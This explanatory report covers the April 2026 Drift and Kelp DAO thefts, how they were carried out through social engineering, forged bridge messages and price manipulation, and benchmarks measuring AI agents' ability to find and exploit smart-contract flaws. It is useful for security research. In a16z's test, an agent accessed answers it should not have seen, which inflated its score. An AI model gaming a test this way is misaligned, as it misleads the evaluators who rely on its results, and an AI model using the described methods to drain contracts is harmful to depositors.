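# How the crypto industry and security experts reacted to the AI-linked DeFi hacks of 2026

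## DeFi and the two thefts of April 2026

Decentralized finance (DeFi) is the trading, lending and borrowing of cryptoassets through software on a blockchain, without a bank or broker. In April 2026, thieves took about $577 million from two DeFi projects, Drift and Kelp DAO, in attacks seventeen days apart. Some investigators suspected that the thieves had used artificial intelligence (AI). For the rest of the year, security experts and DeFi developers and investors argued over whether AI had made the sector's code too easy to attack, and what to do if it had. Much of that argument depends on how DeFi holds money and what went wrong in these two cases.

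### How DeFi works

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement with one another. Ethereum and Solana, the two that matter most here, also store programs. A smart contract is such a program that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. A protocol is a set of smart contracts that offers one financial service, with a team and rules behind it.

Aave, the largest lending protocol, pools cryptoassets from depositors, who earn interest. Borrowers need no credit check, but before drawing on the pool they must lock up other assets worth more than the loan as collateral. The contract takes its prices from an oracle, a service that feeds outside data to the blockchain. If the collateral falls too far in value, anyone may repay the loan and take the collateral at a discount.

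People in the sector measure its size by total value locked (TVL), the market value of the assets deposited in a protocol or in DeFi as a whole, but estimates vary. The Miami Herald's *Hackers armed with AI stoke fears for $130 billion crypto sector*, a Bloomberg article of May 2026, gives its estimate in the headline. The Block's *LayerZero says North Korea's Lazarus likely behind Kelp DAO exploit* gave a TVL of $86 billion just after the second theft, following a 7% fall in a day. That fall is too small to explain the gap, so the two figures must measure different things. TVL can count the same dollar twice, for example when someone deposits ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, with one protocol, gets a token in return, and deposits that token with another.

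The ability of protocols to build on one another in this way is called composability. Kelp DAO, for example, takes deposits of ether, stakes them (locks them up to help secure Ethereum, for a reward) and issues a tradeable receipt called rsETH. The holder can then borrow against the rsETH on Aave. Neither team has to negotiate with a bank, but Aave's depositors now rely on Kelp being sound, and on everything Kelp relies on.

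One of those things was a bridge, software that moves assets or messages between blockchains. To use rsETH on another chain, a holder locked it in a contract on Ethereum, and Kelp's bridge minted a matching copy on the other chain. To get the original back, the holder destroyed the copy, and a message to Ethereum released the locked rsETH. The locked amount should therefore never fall below the number of copies in circulation. The message is the weak point, because Ethereum can't check other blockchains itself and someone has to confirm that the copy was destroyed. On LayerZero, the messaging system under Kelp's bridge, outside verifiers watch the first chain and sign a statement for the second, and each application chooses how many verifiers must agree.

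Protocols also need administrators to add new assets, adjust limits and repair faults. Giving one person that power would be reckless, so teams commonly use a multisig, a wallet whose transactions need signatures from a set number of key holders, such as two out of five. Careful teams also add a timelock, a compulsory wait between approval and execution that gives others time to spot a bad decision and stop it.

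### Why stolen assets rarely come back

A thief can study a DeFi protocol at leisure because most teams publish their code and the blockchain shows every balance. Once the thief moves the funds, the transfer settles in minutes or less, and no intermediary can refuse or reverse it.

In its recovery plan, Drift (2026) traced 130,259 stolen ETH, worth about $293 million, to four wallets that anyone could look up but only the thieves had the keys to. In July one of the wallets sent 23,094 ETH through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes funds to hide their origin. At the end of September the other three still held nearly $286 million, according to The Block's *Drift opens exploit recovery claims with initial payouts of just over 1%* (2026), and only about $9.2 million of the stolen assets had been frozen. Drift, by then trading as Velocity, had just begun to let victims claim one recovery token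 for each dollar lost. Each token paid out slightly more than one cent. Holders who wait may get more, since the exchange has promised most of its net revenue to the pool, though the first day's contribution was $31. The stablecoin company Tether has also committed up to $127.5 million to the relaunch and to user recovery.

Intervention is possible in exceptional cases. After the Kelp theft, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, took back 30,766 ETH from an address the thief controlled. This was worth about $71 million, roughly a quarter of the sum stolen from Kelp. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) explains that nine of the council's twelve key holders can change Arbitrum's code. In a single transaction, they added a function that could act in the thief's name without the thief's key, moved the ether and removed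 the function. The law firm called the decision surprising and perhaps controversial, because many users had assumed that no such power existed.

With so little hope of getting assets back, protocol teams put their effort into preventing theft. Before 2026, they usually relied on three protections. They had outside specialists review the code before launch (an audit), offered a reward to anyone who reported a flaw instead of using it (a bug bounty), and kept the power to pause the contracts in an emergency. Audits and bounties mostly target code flaws, which are errors in a contract's logic. A pause helps only if someone notices the attack in time.

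### Drift, 1 April

Drift was the largest derivatives exchange of its kind on Solana. In the autumn of 2025, people posing as a quantitative trading firm approached its contributors at a crypto conference. According to The Hacker News (2026), which drew on Drift's own account, the impostors met contributors in several countries over six months, discussed trading strategies with them in a group chat, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the exchange. They also shared software, and Drift suspects that one contributor copied a malicious code repository and another installed a fake wallet app.

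The thieves needed control of Drift's Security Council, a two-of-five multisig with no timelock. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs how they got it. A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes, so a signature obtained by trickery soon becomes useless, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. By 23 March the thieves had induced two council members to sign durable-nonce transactions, apparently by making them look routine. Drift replaced a council member on 27 March, which cancelled those signatures, but three days later the thieves had obtained enough new ones.

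Meanwhile, the thieves created fake collateral. They issued 750 million units of a worthless coin, CarbonVote Token, and traded it among themselves until it had a price history near one dollar. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) estimates that a few thousand dollars of real money backed that market. At about 16:05 UTC on 1 April, the thieves submitted the signed transactions and became Drift's administrators. They listed the coin as collateral, inflated its price through an oracle they controlled, lifted the withdrawal limits and took real assets in 31 withdrawals over about twelve minutes. Drift paused the protocol at 18:31, more than two hours later.

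BlockSec put the loss at $285.3 million, based on the account that made the withdrawals, and the press has mostly used that figure. Drift later put it at $295.4 million. BlockSec found no code flaw and no stolen key, only valid signatures on transactions that the signers had misunderstood. Critics faulted the signers' employer. Gizmodo (2026) reported questions about why people who could sign for hundreds of millions of dollars could install unvetted apps on the devices they used for signing, and one crypto lawyer spoke of civil negligence. Even a one-day timelock would have given Drift a chance to notice the change of administrator before it took effect.

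### Kelp DAO, 18 April

The attack on Kelp began at another company, LayerZero, where a developer fell for a similar trick on 6 March and copied a malicious code repository, according to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026). The intruders stole the developer's login sessions and broke into the servers that LayerZero's verifier used to check activity on other blockchains. They altered two groups of these servers to send false data to the verifier but true data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. The verifier also used an outside provider, so on 18 April they flooded that provider with traffic until it dropped out. An hour later, at 17:35 UTC, the verifier signed a message falsely stating that someone had destroyed 116,500 rsETH on the Unichain network. Kelp's contract on Ethereum then released the originals, worth about $292 million, which reduced its balance from 116,723 rsETH to 223.

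Kelp had set its bridge to accept the word of a single verifier, LayerZero's own. With a second, independent one the thieves would have had to deceive both at once. A further forged message, for 40,000 rsETH, got past the same verifier but failed, because by then Kelp had frozen the receiving address. At the same price that freeze saved about $100 million, which is the best showing the usual protection made all month. The audit was no help. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) points out that the contract did what its designers meant it to do. (The firm's post argues for formal modeling as the remedy, so it has an interest in saying that audits fall short, but no one seems to dispute the point.)

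LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the next day, blamed the loss on Kelp's choice of a single verifier against repeated advice. LayerZero's fuller report in May added that Kelp had once required two verifiers and had cut the number to one. Kelp replied that LayerZero had approved the setup, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*. Kelp has a fair point, because the setup was not unusual. About 47% of applications on LayerZero had a similar arrangement at the time, by a count that ForkLog cites, and LayerZero had let its verifier sign for them.

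Drift announced in June that the security firm Mandiant had attributed the Drift theft to a North Korean group it tracks as UNC6862. Mandiant and CrowdStrike, both working for LayerZero, attributed the Kelp theft to North Korea with high confidence.

### The run on Aave

Selling 116,500 rsETH quickly would have driven down its price, so the thieves borrowed against it instead. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, they deposited 89,567 rsETH, then worth $221 million, as collateral and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all of it in ether. Aave froze rsETH at about 19:00 UTC, almost an hour and a half after the theft. The thieves had no reason to repay the loans, so the ether pool was left with collateral of uncertain value.

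The copies of rsETH on other chains now had only about 26% of their backing, and Aave's losses depended on how Kelp divided the shortfall. Aave estimated that its unpaid loans would come to $123.7 million if Kelp spread the loss over all rsETH holders, or $230.1 million if the loss fell only on the copies. In the second case, the shortfall on Mantle, a smaller network, would have equaled 71% of the ether pool there. Nobody outside Kelp knew which option it would choose, and depositors who withdrew early would be paid in full either way.

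Depositors responded by withdrawing their money. Aave's TVL fell from $26.3 billion to $17.7 billion in two days, according to ForkLog's *Investors pull more than $8.6bn from Aave after Kelp hack*, a drop usually rounded to $9 billion. (An analyst using a broader measure, total deposits, counted a fall of $15.1 billion from $48.5 billion over three and a half days.) Depositors who tried to withdraw later could not, because all the money remaining in their pools was lent out. This trapped about $5.1 billion in the two main dollar-linked tokens. LayerZero had said that there was no contagion to other applications, which was right in the sense it meant, since no other bridge accepted a forged message, but the damage spread through collateral.

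Aave then needed a rescue, so its founder and allied projects formed a relief fund, DeFi United, which had secured more than $300 million by 30 April. Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) called it the largest coordinated rescue in the sector's history and noted worries about moral hazard, the risk that people take less care when they expect others to bail them out. Aave liquidated the thieves' positions on 6 May, and Kelp put back the last of the missing rsETH about five weeks after the theft. Many depositors still stayed away. Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack* (2026) reported that Aave held $14.9 billion in August, 43% less than on the day of the theft. Aave has maintained throughout that its contracts worked as designed, which is true, but the design allowed them to accept $221 million of stolen collateral at full price.

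Drift's failure spread too, on a smaller scale. Carrot, a DeFi project with exposure to Drift, announced on 30 April that it would close.

### Counting April's losses

Firms that track crypto theft reported slightly different totals for April 2026. The security firm CertiK counted just over $650 million, while PeckShield, also a security firm, counted $647 million in 40 hacks. The data site DefiLlama counted about $630 million in 27 or 28 exploits.

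The totals differ mainly because trackers do not count the same things. CryptoPotato's *KelpDAO and Drift Lead Devastating $650M Crypto Hack Wave of April* (2026) breaks down CertiK's total, which includes $3.5 million lost to phishing and $16.2 million from Grinex, a centralized exchange and therefore not DeFi. CertiK's figure for DeFi projects alone is $609.3 million. Trackers also differ on how small an incident is worth listing, which changes the number of hacks considerably but barely affects the total. They also have to choose a price for the stolen assets. Replacing the usual $285 million for Drift with Drift's own figure would add $10 million to any of these totals, half the gap between the highest and the lowest.

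Drift and Kelp account for around nine-tenths of the money lost in April on all three counts. The rest came to between $53 million and $73 million. In CertiK's count, about $35 million of the rest was from Grinex and a protocol called Rhea Finance. But the number of DeFi exploits in April was also a record, almost double March's, and most were small.

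## December 2025 to April 2026: tests of whether AI can find and exploit flaws in DeFi code

Cheaper attacks on DeFi code would explain the record number of small exploits, and researchers had been testing since 2025 whether AI made such attacks cheaper. Several teams gave AI agents (language models that can run programs, read the results and try again) access to real smart contracts and counted how many the agents could steal from in simulation. The scores range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the contracts and how much help the agent had. Experts on both sides of the 2026 argument cited them.

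DeFi is unusually well suited to such tests because a researcher can copy a blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment and let an agent attack the copy on a private computer. The copy has the same contracts and balances as the original, so the researcher can calculate in dollars what the agent would have stolen, and nobody loses anything. The main difficulty is that a model's training data may include accounts of the thefts, since most test cases come from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of past exploits rebuilt as runnable code. The most informative cases are therefore thefts that took place after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. There are never many of these, and some of the best-known percentages are based on twenty cases or fewer.

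### Anthropic's study of December 2025

Arthur Gervais of University College London and Liyi Zhou of the University of Sydney built one of the first of these agents, A1, in 2025. It produced working exploits for 63% of the past thefts in one test set, and its exploits took $9.33 million in simulation. Xiao, Killian and colleagues cited that work in December 2025, when they published a much larger test. They had carried it out in two research fellowships, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

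The team collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two similar networks. For each contract, the agent got the source code, background information such as the contract's balances, a million units of the network's own currency, and one hour. It had to find the flaw itself and write a program that made a profit of at least 0.1 ether or the equivalent coin. Ten models had up to eight attempts at each contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%, for $550.1 million in simulated theft.

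That total includes many thefts that could have been in the models' training data. Thieves exploited only 34 of the contracts after the models' cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 was the best single model, exploiting 13 of the 20 contracts hacked after its own cutoff. A year earlier, AI agents could exploit only 2% of the recent cases, for about $5,000. The team calculated that simulated takings doubled roughly every 1.3 months over that year.

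The doubling time is one of the study's most quoted figures but also one of its shakiest, because it is based on the amount of money taken, and two of the 19 contracts account for 92% of that. Without those two, the $4.6 million total falls to about $370,000. That is still more than seventy times the figure of a year earlier, so growth was fast, but the exact rate depends heavily on two lucky finds. Xiao and colleagues still had a decent reason to count dollars, because a simple success rate would have scored GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 as equal on a contract where GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same flaw. Opus 4.5 took more because it went on to attack everything else that shared the flaw.

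They also concluded that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own. The test doesn't support a claim that broad, because the team excluded every theft that involved a stolen key or a deceived employee, which the agents had no means of attempting. The benchmark would have excluded both the Drift and Kelp hacks for this reason. The agents also knew that each contract contained an exploitable flaw, whereas a thief has to search through contracts that mostly have none.

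Xiao and colleagues also found that, among 48 contracts exploited in 2025, the complexity of the code had almost no relationship to the amount stolen, with correlations between -0.02 and -0.10. The amount stolen depended instead on how much money the contract held. But all 48 contracts had been exploited, so the comparison can't show how many complicated contracts thieves had looked at and given up on.

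### What the $1.22 paid for

To test whether an attacker could make a profit, the team needed contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on BNB Smart Chain between April and October 2025, and kept the 2,849 tokens that had published code, recent trading and at least $1,000 in their trading pools. On 3 October, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examined all of them once in simulation.

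Both agents found the same two previously unknown flaws, together worth $3,694. One contract had a function for estimating a user's rewards that the developers had forgotten to mark as read-only, so anyone who asked for an estimate received extra tokens. The other contract collected trading fees for whoever had launched a token, but anyone could claim the fees if that person had not named an account to receive them.

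GPT-5's scan cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per contract. The $1.22 figure is the average cost of checking one contract that probably has no flaw, though press accounts have sometimes attached it to the 405 exploited contracts. Finding each flaw cost $1,738 on average, and exploiting it would have brought in an average of $1,847, leaving an attacker with a profit of $109 per flaw and $218 for the whole scan.

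The profit was too small to motivate a thief, but Xiao and colleagues expected the margin to widen. An attacker could skip unpromising contracts, and the models were getting more efficient. Across four generations of Claude, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. An anonymous rescuer got to the first contract's money before any thief did. The team could not reach the second contract's developer, and four days after the agent found the flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000. These outcomes, more than the profit, show that AI agents were already finding the same flaws in small targets as human attackers, at about the same time. The scan did not test whether they could do the same to a large lender like Aave, which specialists had been examining for years.

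In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier shared the results with a wider security audience. He has long argued that smart contracts are a bad idea because a human process is itself a security feature. The Drift hack complicates this view because the thieves got in through a human process, but it also lends the view some support because no one could refuse the withdrawals once they began.

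### EVMbench and the figure of 70%

In February 2026 OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released a second benchmark, EVMbench. EVM stands for Ethereum Virtual Machine, the software that runs Ethereum's contracts. The benchmark uses serious flaws that human auditors had reported in 40 reviews, most of them open competitions among auditors, rather than past thefts. The three tasks for an AI agent are to find the flaws in a project's code, repair them without breaking anything, and use them to drain a contract on a private blockchain.

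According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72% at exploiting flaws when the benchmark launched, while the best detection score was 45.6%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The best agent repaired 41.5% of the flaws. The exploitation task covers only a selected 24 of the 120 flaws. People in crypto mostly remember the result given in *Is DeFi's Security Model Broken?* (Christopher, 2026), which credits it to Alpin Yukseloglu, who co-authored the benchmark: in six months, models went from detecting 12 or 13% of fund-draining bugs to detecting more than 70%. The rise is real, but the score above 70% is for exploitation, not detection.

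OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives slightly different numbers, with 117 flaws and an exploitation score of 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. By OpenAI's figures, the score roughly doubled in half a year rather than rising sixfold. The lower starting point behind the sixfold figure may come from an older model or a different count.

Agents were better at draining a contract than at finding its flaws. OpenAI's explanation is that draining a contract is a clear goal, and an agent can keep trying until the money moves. Agents looking for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one. Hints also helped, raising one agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. The benchmark paper concluded that finding flaws was the main obstacle and that exploiting them was comparatively easy.

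Two groups of security specialists disputed the results within weeks. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts and maintains a widely used library of them, objected that most of the audit reports dated from 2024 and 2025. The leading models had probably been trained on them, and reproducing a known flaw doesn't show that a model can find a new one. OpenZeppelin's researchers then checked some of the newest cases, where training data would help least, and judged four of the supposed serious flaws to be invalid. One depended on a kind of arithmetic error that the programming language has blocked automatically for years. As an audit firm, OpenZeppelin has an interest in showing that AI can't yet replace auditors, but it explained its reasons for each case, and anyone who reads the code can check them.

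Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reran the tests in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, using 26 combinations of model, settings and supporting software. (Zhou works for BlockSec, the firm that reconstructed the Drift theft.) Their best detection score, 47.5%, was much the same as in the original tests. Their best exploitation score was 61.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50% on exploitation, depending on its settings, well below what OpenAI had reported. Changing the supporting software shifted detection scores by up to five percentage points, enough to reorder the rankings. They ran most combinations only once, so small gaps between scores mean little.

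Peng and colleagues also tested agents on 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, too recent for any model to have seen in training. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the team could grade. Five agents then tried to exploit all 22, with six hours for each, and all 110 attempts failed. The agents spent most of the time reading code without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions, and others knew too little about the outside protocols that the target relied on. Peng and colleagues argued that the results directly contradicted OpenAI's conclusion and showed that agents can find many flaws in real targets but can't exploit them.

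Zero out of 110 is hard to reconcile with the December study, in which an older model, Opus 4.5, exploited 13 out of 20 recent cases. The different set-ups probably explain much of the gap. Xiao and colleagues provided the source code and a large amount of starting capital, and counted the best of eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made the agents collect the information and prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. Their test is more realistic in this respect, because a real attacker has to do that work. But a real attacker can also try as often as he likes, and can write the missing steps once and reuse them on every later target. The result is therefore better evidence about an agent working unaided than about a criminal who uses one as a tool.

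### Price manipulation and a16z's experiment

The crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) studied price manipulation, a difficult class of attack in which the attacker distorts a price that a protocol relies on and then trades or borrows at the false price. Drift's thieves did a version of this with an oracle they controlled, but many protocols read the price from a trading pool.

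Such a pool holds two assets and sets the price by the ratio between them. Suppose it holds 1,000 tokens and $1 million, so that a token costs $1,000. Many pools keep the product of the two amounts constant, so a buyer who takes out 500 tokens must put in another $1 million. That leaves $2 million against 500 tokens, and a price of $4,000. A lending protocol that takes its price from this pool will now accept the token as collateral at four times its former value, though the token itself hasn't changed. The attacker can borrow the $1 million through a flash loan, which requires no collateral and is repaid within the same transaction.

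The usual fix is to combine prices from several sources and ignore pools that are too small, but many developers have not done this. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) lists relying on a single pool's price for a whole platform as a common design error, because an attacker then has to distort only that pool. *DeFiFusion* (2026) counts 225 DeFi applications that lost $804.3 million in total to price manipulation between 2020 and 2026.

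Profiting from this kind of flaw takes much more than finding it, and is a problem in finance as much as in programming. If a contract fails to check who is requesting a withdrawal, anyone who notices can withdraw funds. A protocol that relies on one pool for its prices also has a visible weakness, but an attacker has to spend money to move the price, both on fees and on overpriced tokens. The attacker then has to gain more than that from the protocol before the price falls back. Whether this is possible depends on the size of the pool, the protocol's lending limits and how much it has left to lend, and working it out may involve several other protocols.

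On 28 April 2026, ten days after the Kelp theft, *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, by Park and Gleason, reported a test of what a person with no expertise could do with a commercially available AI tool. Park and Gleason used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and built nothing special around it. They gave the agent 20 past cases of price manipulation on Ethereum and told it to find the price-manipulation flaw in each contract and write a working exploit. They counted a simulated profit of more than $100 as success. The agent succeeded in ten cases on the first run, but it had accessed answers it should not have seen. After Park and Gleason blocked that access and reran the test, it succeeded in two cases, or 10%.

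Park and Gleason then gave the agent written guidance based on their analysis of the same 20 thefts. They had sorted the thefts into patterns and written a procedure to follow, with templates for several types of attack. The agent now succeeded in 14 cases, or 70%. They meant this figure as an upper limit. It is nearly useless for predicting how agents would do against an unfamiliar protocol, because the guidance came from the cases in the test. The agent still failed in six cases despite having notes on all of them, so something other than a lack of knowledge was holding it back.

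In every failed case the agent had correctly identified the flaw, a result that supporters of AI auditing like. The instructions had helped it a good deal by telling it that a flaw existed and what kind it was. The agent failed at later steps. In one case it worked out most of the attack, then assessed each lending market separately and decided that none would be profitable, whereas the real thief had combined them. In another it searched for assets to borrow, found almost none and stopped, although the profit had been in the collateral itself. In a third it found the right strategy but underestimated the return and abandoned it.

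Some of these failures were closer to bad judgment than to inability. Park and Gleason first set the threshold for success at $10,000, and the agent often gave up because it estimated that it could not reach that amount, even where the real thief took more than $1 million. When they lowered the threshold to $100, the agent persisted with the same strategies and succeeded more often. Better instructions might therefore fix some of the failures with little effort. *EvoPoC* (2026) describes the same gap between recognizing a flaw and exploiting it in a single case, where GPT-5 recognized a price-manipulation flaw in all five attempts but never produced a working exploit.

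In April, the 10% figure was good news for DeFi teams, at least regarding amateur attackers. The 70% figure is more relevant to professional thieves, who can write their own guidance using the record of past attacks. Both figures are for GPT-5.4. A stronger model already existed when the experiment was published, but the researchers had not been able to test it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, between the Drift and Kelp thefts. Anthropic judged the model too capable at hacking for general release, so it offered access to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program meant to secure the world's most critical software before attackers had anything similar. By June about 150 organizations had used it, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Fable 5*.

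People in crypto complained that no crypto project had been given access to Mythos. Park and Gleason, who work for one of the sector's prominent investors, could say only that they planned to test it once they got access. The complaint had some merit, because DeFi protocols hold tens of billions of dollars and anyone can read their code. A head start over attackers also matters more to them than to most software companies, since stolen funds are rarely recovered. Anthropic prioritized software that far more people depend on, such as browsers and operating systems. That was a defensible choice when places were limited, but it left DeFi developers without access to the tool during the worst month in their sector's history.

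They also could not check how good Mythos Preview was. Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model on an updated version of the December benchmark. The test used 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, later than the cutoff of any model compared. Mythos Preview had eight attempts at each and exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulated funds. The next-best Claude model took about $20 million. One of the 12 contracts was exploited only by Mythos Preview.

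Twelve cases is a small sample, and a few large contracts can again dominate the total. Cheng and colleagues calculated that takings had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That figure deserves at least as much caution as the earlier one, which they give as 1.1 months and the December post gives as 1.3. The perfect score, however, doesn't depend on how the money is counted. It also weakens the argument that agents can find flaws but not exploit them, which was based on models from February and March. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of the 12 cases involved price manipulation, so the result can't settle a16z's question.

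The improvement extended beyond smart contracts. In a test on 41 old flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases, while no other model did so in any case with the same supporting software. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, also found a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws in code. The runner-up's $20 million may matter more for DeFi than Mythos Preview's $35 million, because restricting Mythos Preview kept the strongest tool away from thieves, but the runner-up was more than half as productive.

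### Results since June 2026

Later tests have used many more cases, and their scores are lower. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 541 past exploits and tested ten combinations of model and software in June. In the detection task, the agents received little more than a contract's address and had to name the type of flaw and the function that contained it. GPT-5.5 did best, with 37.5%. In the exploitation task, the agents were told the type and location of the flaw in advance. GPT-5.5 led again, with an average of 43.7% of what the original thief had taken. Over 200 cases that came to $57.4 million, at a cost of $2.39 per case. Like the $1.22, this low figure excludes the expensive part of the work, which here is finding the flaw.

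The models did worst at repairs. GPT-5.5 produced a patch that blocked the attack and left normal use intact in 23.4% of the cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks but nearly always broke the contract for honest users. Only 153 of the 541 exploited contracts were designed to let a team replace the code after launch, so even a good patch could not have been installed on the rest. On these results, defenders were behind attackers, although AI companies often say the models will help both equally.

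Scores also fell on newer thefts. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 36.3% of the flaws in cases from before 2025 and 20.9% in later ones, while its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues treat all cases from 2025 on as unknown to the models. That assumption is probably too broad, because Cheng and colleagues put the latest training cutoff among the Claude models they tested, which included Opus 4.7, at the start of 2026. The models may have seen some of the later cases in training, so scores on unfamiliar code could be even lower.

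The cheapest models were not far behind more expensive ones in writing exploits. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 36.6% on exploitation at 37 cents per case, compared with 42.3% at $4.45 per case for Opus 4.7. The limits American companies place on their own models do not apply to DeepSeek.

*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 on 387 exploited contracts. Across all three, the agents correctly named the root cause 23.5% of the time. This combined figure is not directly comparable with the best scores in other tests.

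Stronger models have come out since, but most of their published results are for other kinds of software. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits and modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 later matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal hacking tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar advance at OpenAI. In tests against real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

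The smart-contract scores are best read as a minimum estimate of AI's ability. In the large tests of mid-2026, agents without hints found between a quarter and two-fifths of the flaws in contracts that hackers had already stolen from. The strongest model with a published smart-contract score exploited all 12 of the recent cases it was tested on, and its successors are better at exploiting other software.

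Outsiders have had trouble measuring the newest models. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public Mythos-class model whose filters pass hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and rerouted others. An outside test of Fable 5 on smart contracts could therefore easily measure Opus 4.8 instead.

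## April 2026: the argument that AI removes the protection complexity gave

Security specialists who cited these tests in the spring of 2026 mostly argued that if AI made flaws in DeFi code easier to find, more of them would be worth exploiting. The code had always contained flaws, but finding one took rare skill and weeks of reading, so nobody looked for most of them. The researcher Vadim said that finding an exploit had become 100 times cheaper, but writing flawless code had not.

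### Why many flaws went unexploited

Published code can go unread, and some teams never publish theirs. Of the 39,000 new tokens that met the trading requirement in the December study by Xiao and colleagues, only 23,500 had readable source code. The rest were unverified contracts. The public can see only their machine code, which takes longer to understand.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) explained why criminals leave so much software alone. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for an application with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals therefore concentrated on popular software, even though it was better defended. In DeFi, the equivalent of the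 number of users is the amount of money in a contract.

Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, extended the reasoning to well-defended systems in the company's *How AI Is Rewriting the Economics of Security* (2026), published a week before the Drift theft. He gave such systems 19 out of 20 for security. They still had a flaw, but finding and exploiting it took months of expert work and a seven-figure budget, and that cost "was the real defense". Not knowing in advance whether a target would take a week or a year also deterred many attackers. Cheap searches weaken that deterrent too, because attackers lose little money on a dead end.

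Ledger's chief executive, Pascal Gauthier, made the same case in June. According to Ledger's *Who Controls Your Digital Future* (2026), he argued that security by obscurity had worked well enough while attacks were slow and expensive. Both men recommend the kind of hardware Ledger sells as a remedy, but people with other commercial interests described the same change.

Stefanos Chaliasos of the audit firm zkSecurity wrote in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (2026) that advanced cryptographic code had an "accidental shelter" because few attackers could follow it and simpler contracts often held more money. His main example was zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits came in 2026. Friendly hackers used one to rescue about $1.5 million, and a thief used the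 other to take 5 ether. In both cases, the developers had not completed the setup properly. The difficulty of the code had hidden this ordinary mistake, which Chaliasos says a very simple AI prompt detects at once.

The Miami Herald's Bloomberg article quoted two more specialists. Aneirin Flynn, who runs the audit firm Failsafe, said the cost of detecting vulnerabilities was "trending to zero" and the time needed had fallen from months to days or even hours. Niv Yehezkel of the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis said there may have been few elite hackers before AI, but now almost anyone was "just a subscription away from operating like an elite hacker".

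Flynn's claim had better support than Yehezkel's at the time. The December study spent an average of $1,738 on each flaw it found, which is low but not close to zero. The best evidence on skill was a16z's experiment, in which an off-the-shelf agent without expert guidance exploited two of 20 price-manipulation flaws. On that class of attack, an amateur with a subscription still could not come close to matching an elite hacker. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that, for software in general, a cheap model does not reduce the cost of a finished, reliable exploit to the cost of running the model.

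### The arithmetic of a search

An attacker who cares only about money will search a contract if the chance of finding a usable flaw, multiplied by what it would yield, exceeds the cost of the search. Suppose a contract holds $200,000, a specialist's search costs $20,000, and one such contract in a hundred has a flaw that would let a thief take everything. The expected return is only $2,000, so a sensible thief leaves the contract alone. If the cost of the search falls to $200, searching the same contract makes an average profit of $1,800. The amount a contract must hold for a search to break even falls from $2 million to $20,000.

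The outcome in the example depends heavily on how much AI shortens an attacker's work. Flynn's estimate of months cut to days or hours implies a reduction of thirtyfold to several hundredfold, consistent with Vadim's figure. Chaliasos wrote more cautiously that a target that once took weeks might now take days. If that means a sevenfold reduction, the threshold drops only to about $286,000, and the $200,000 contract is still not worth attacking.

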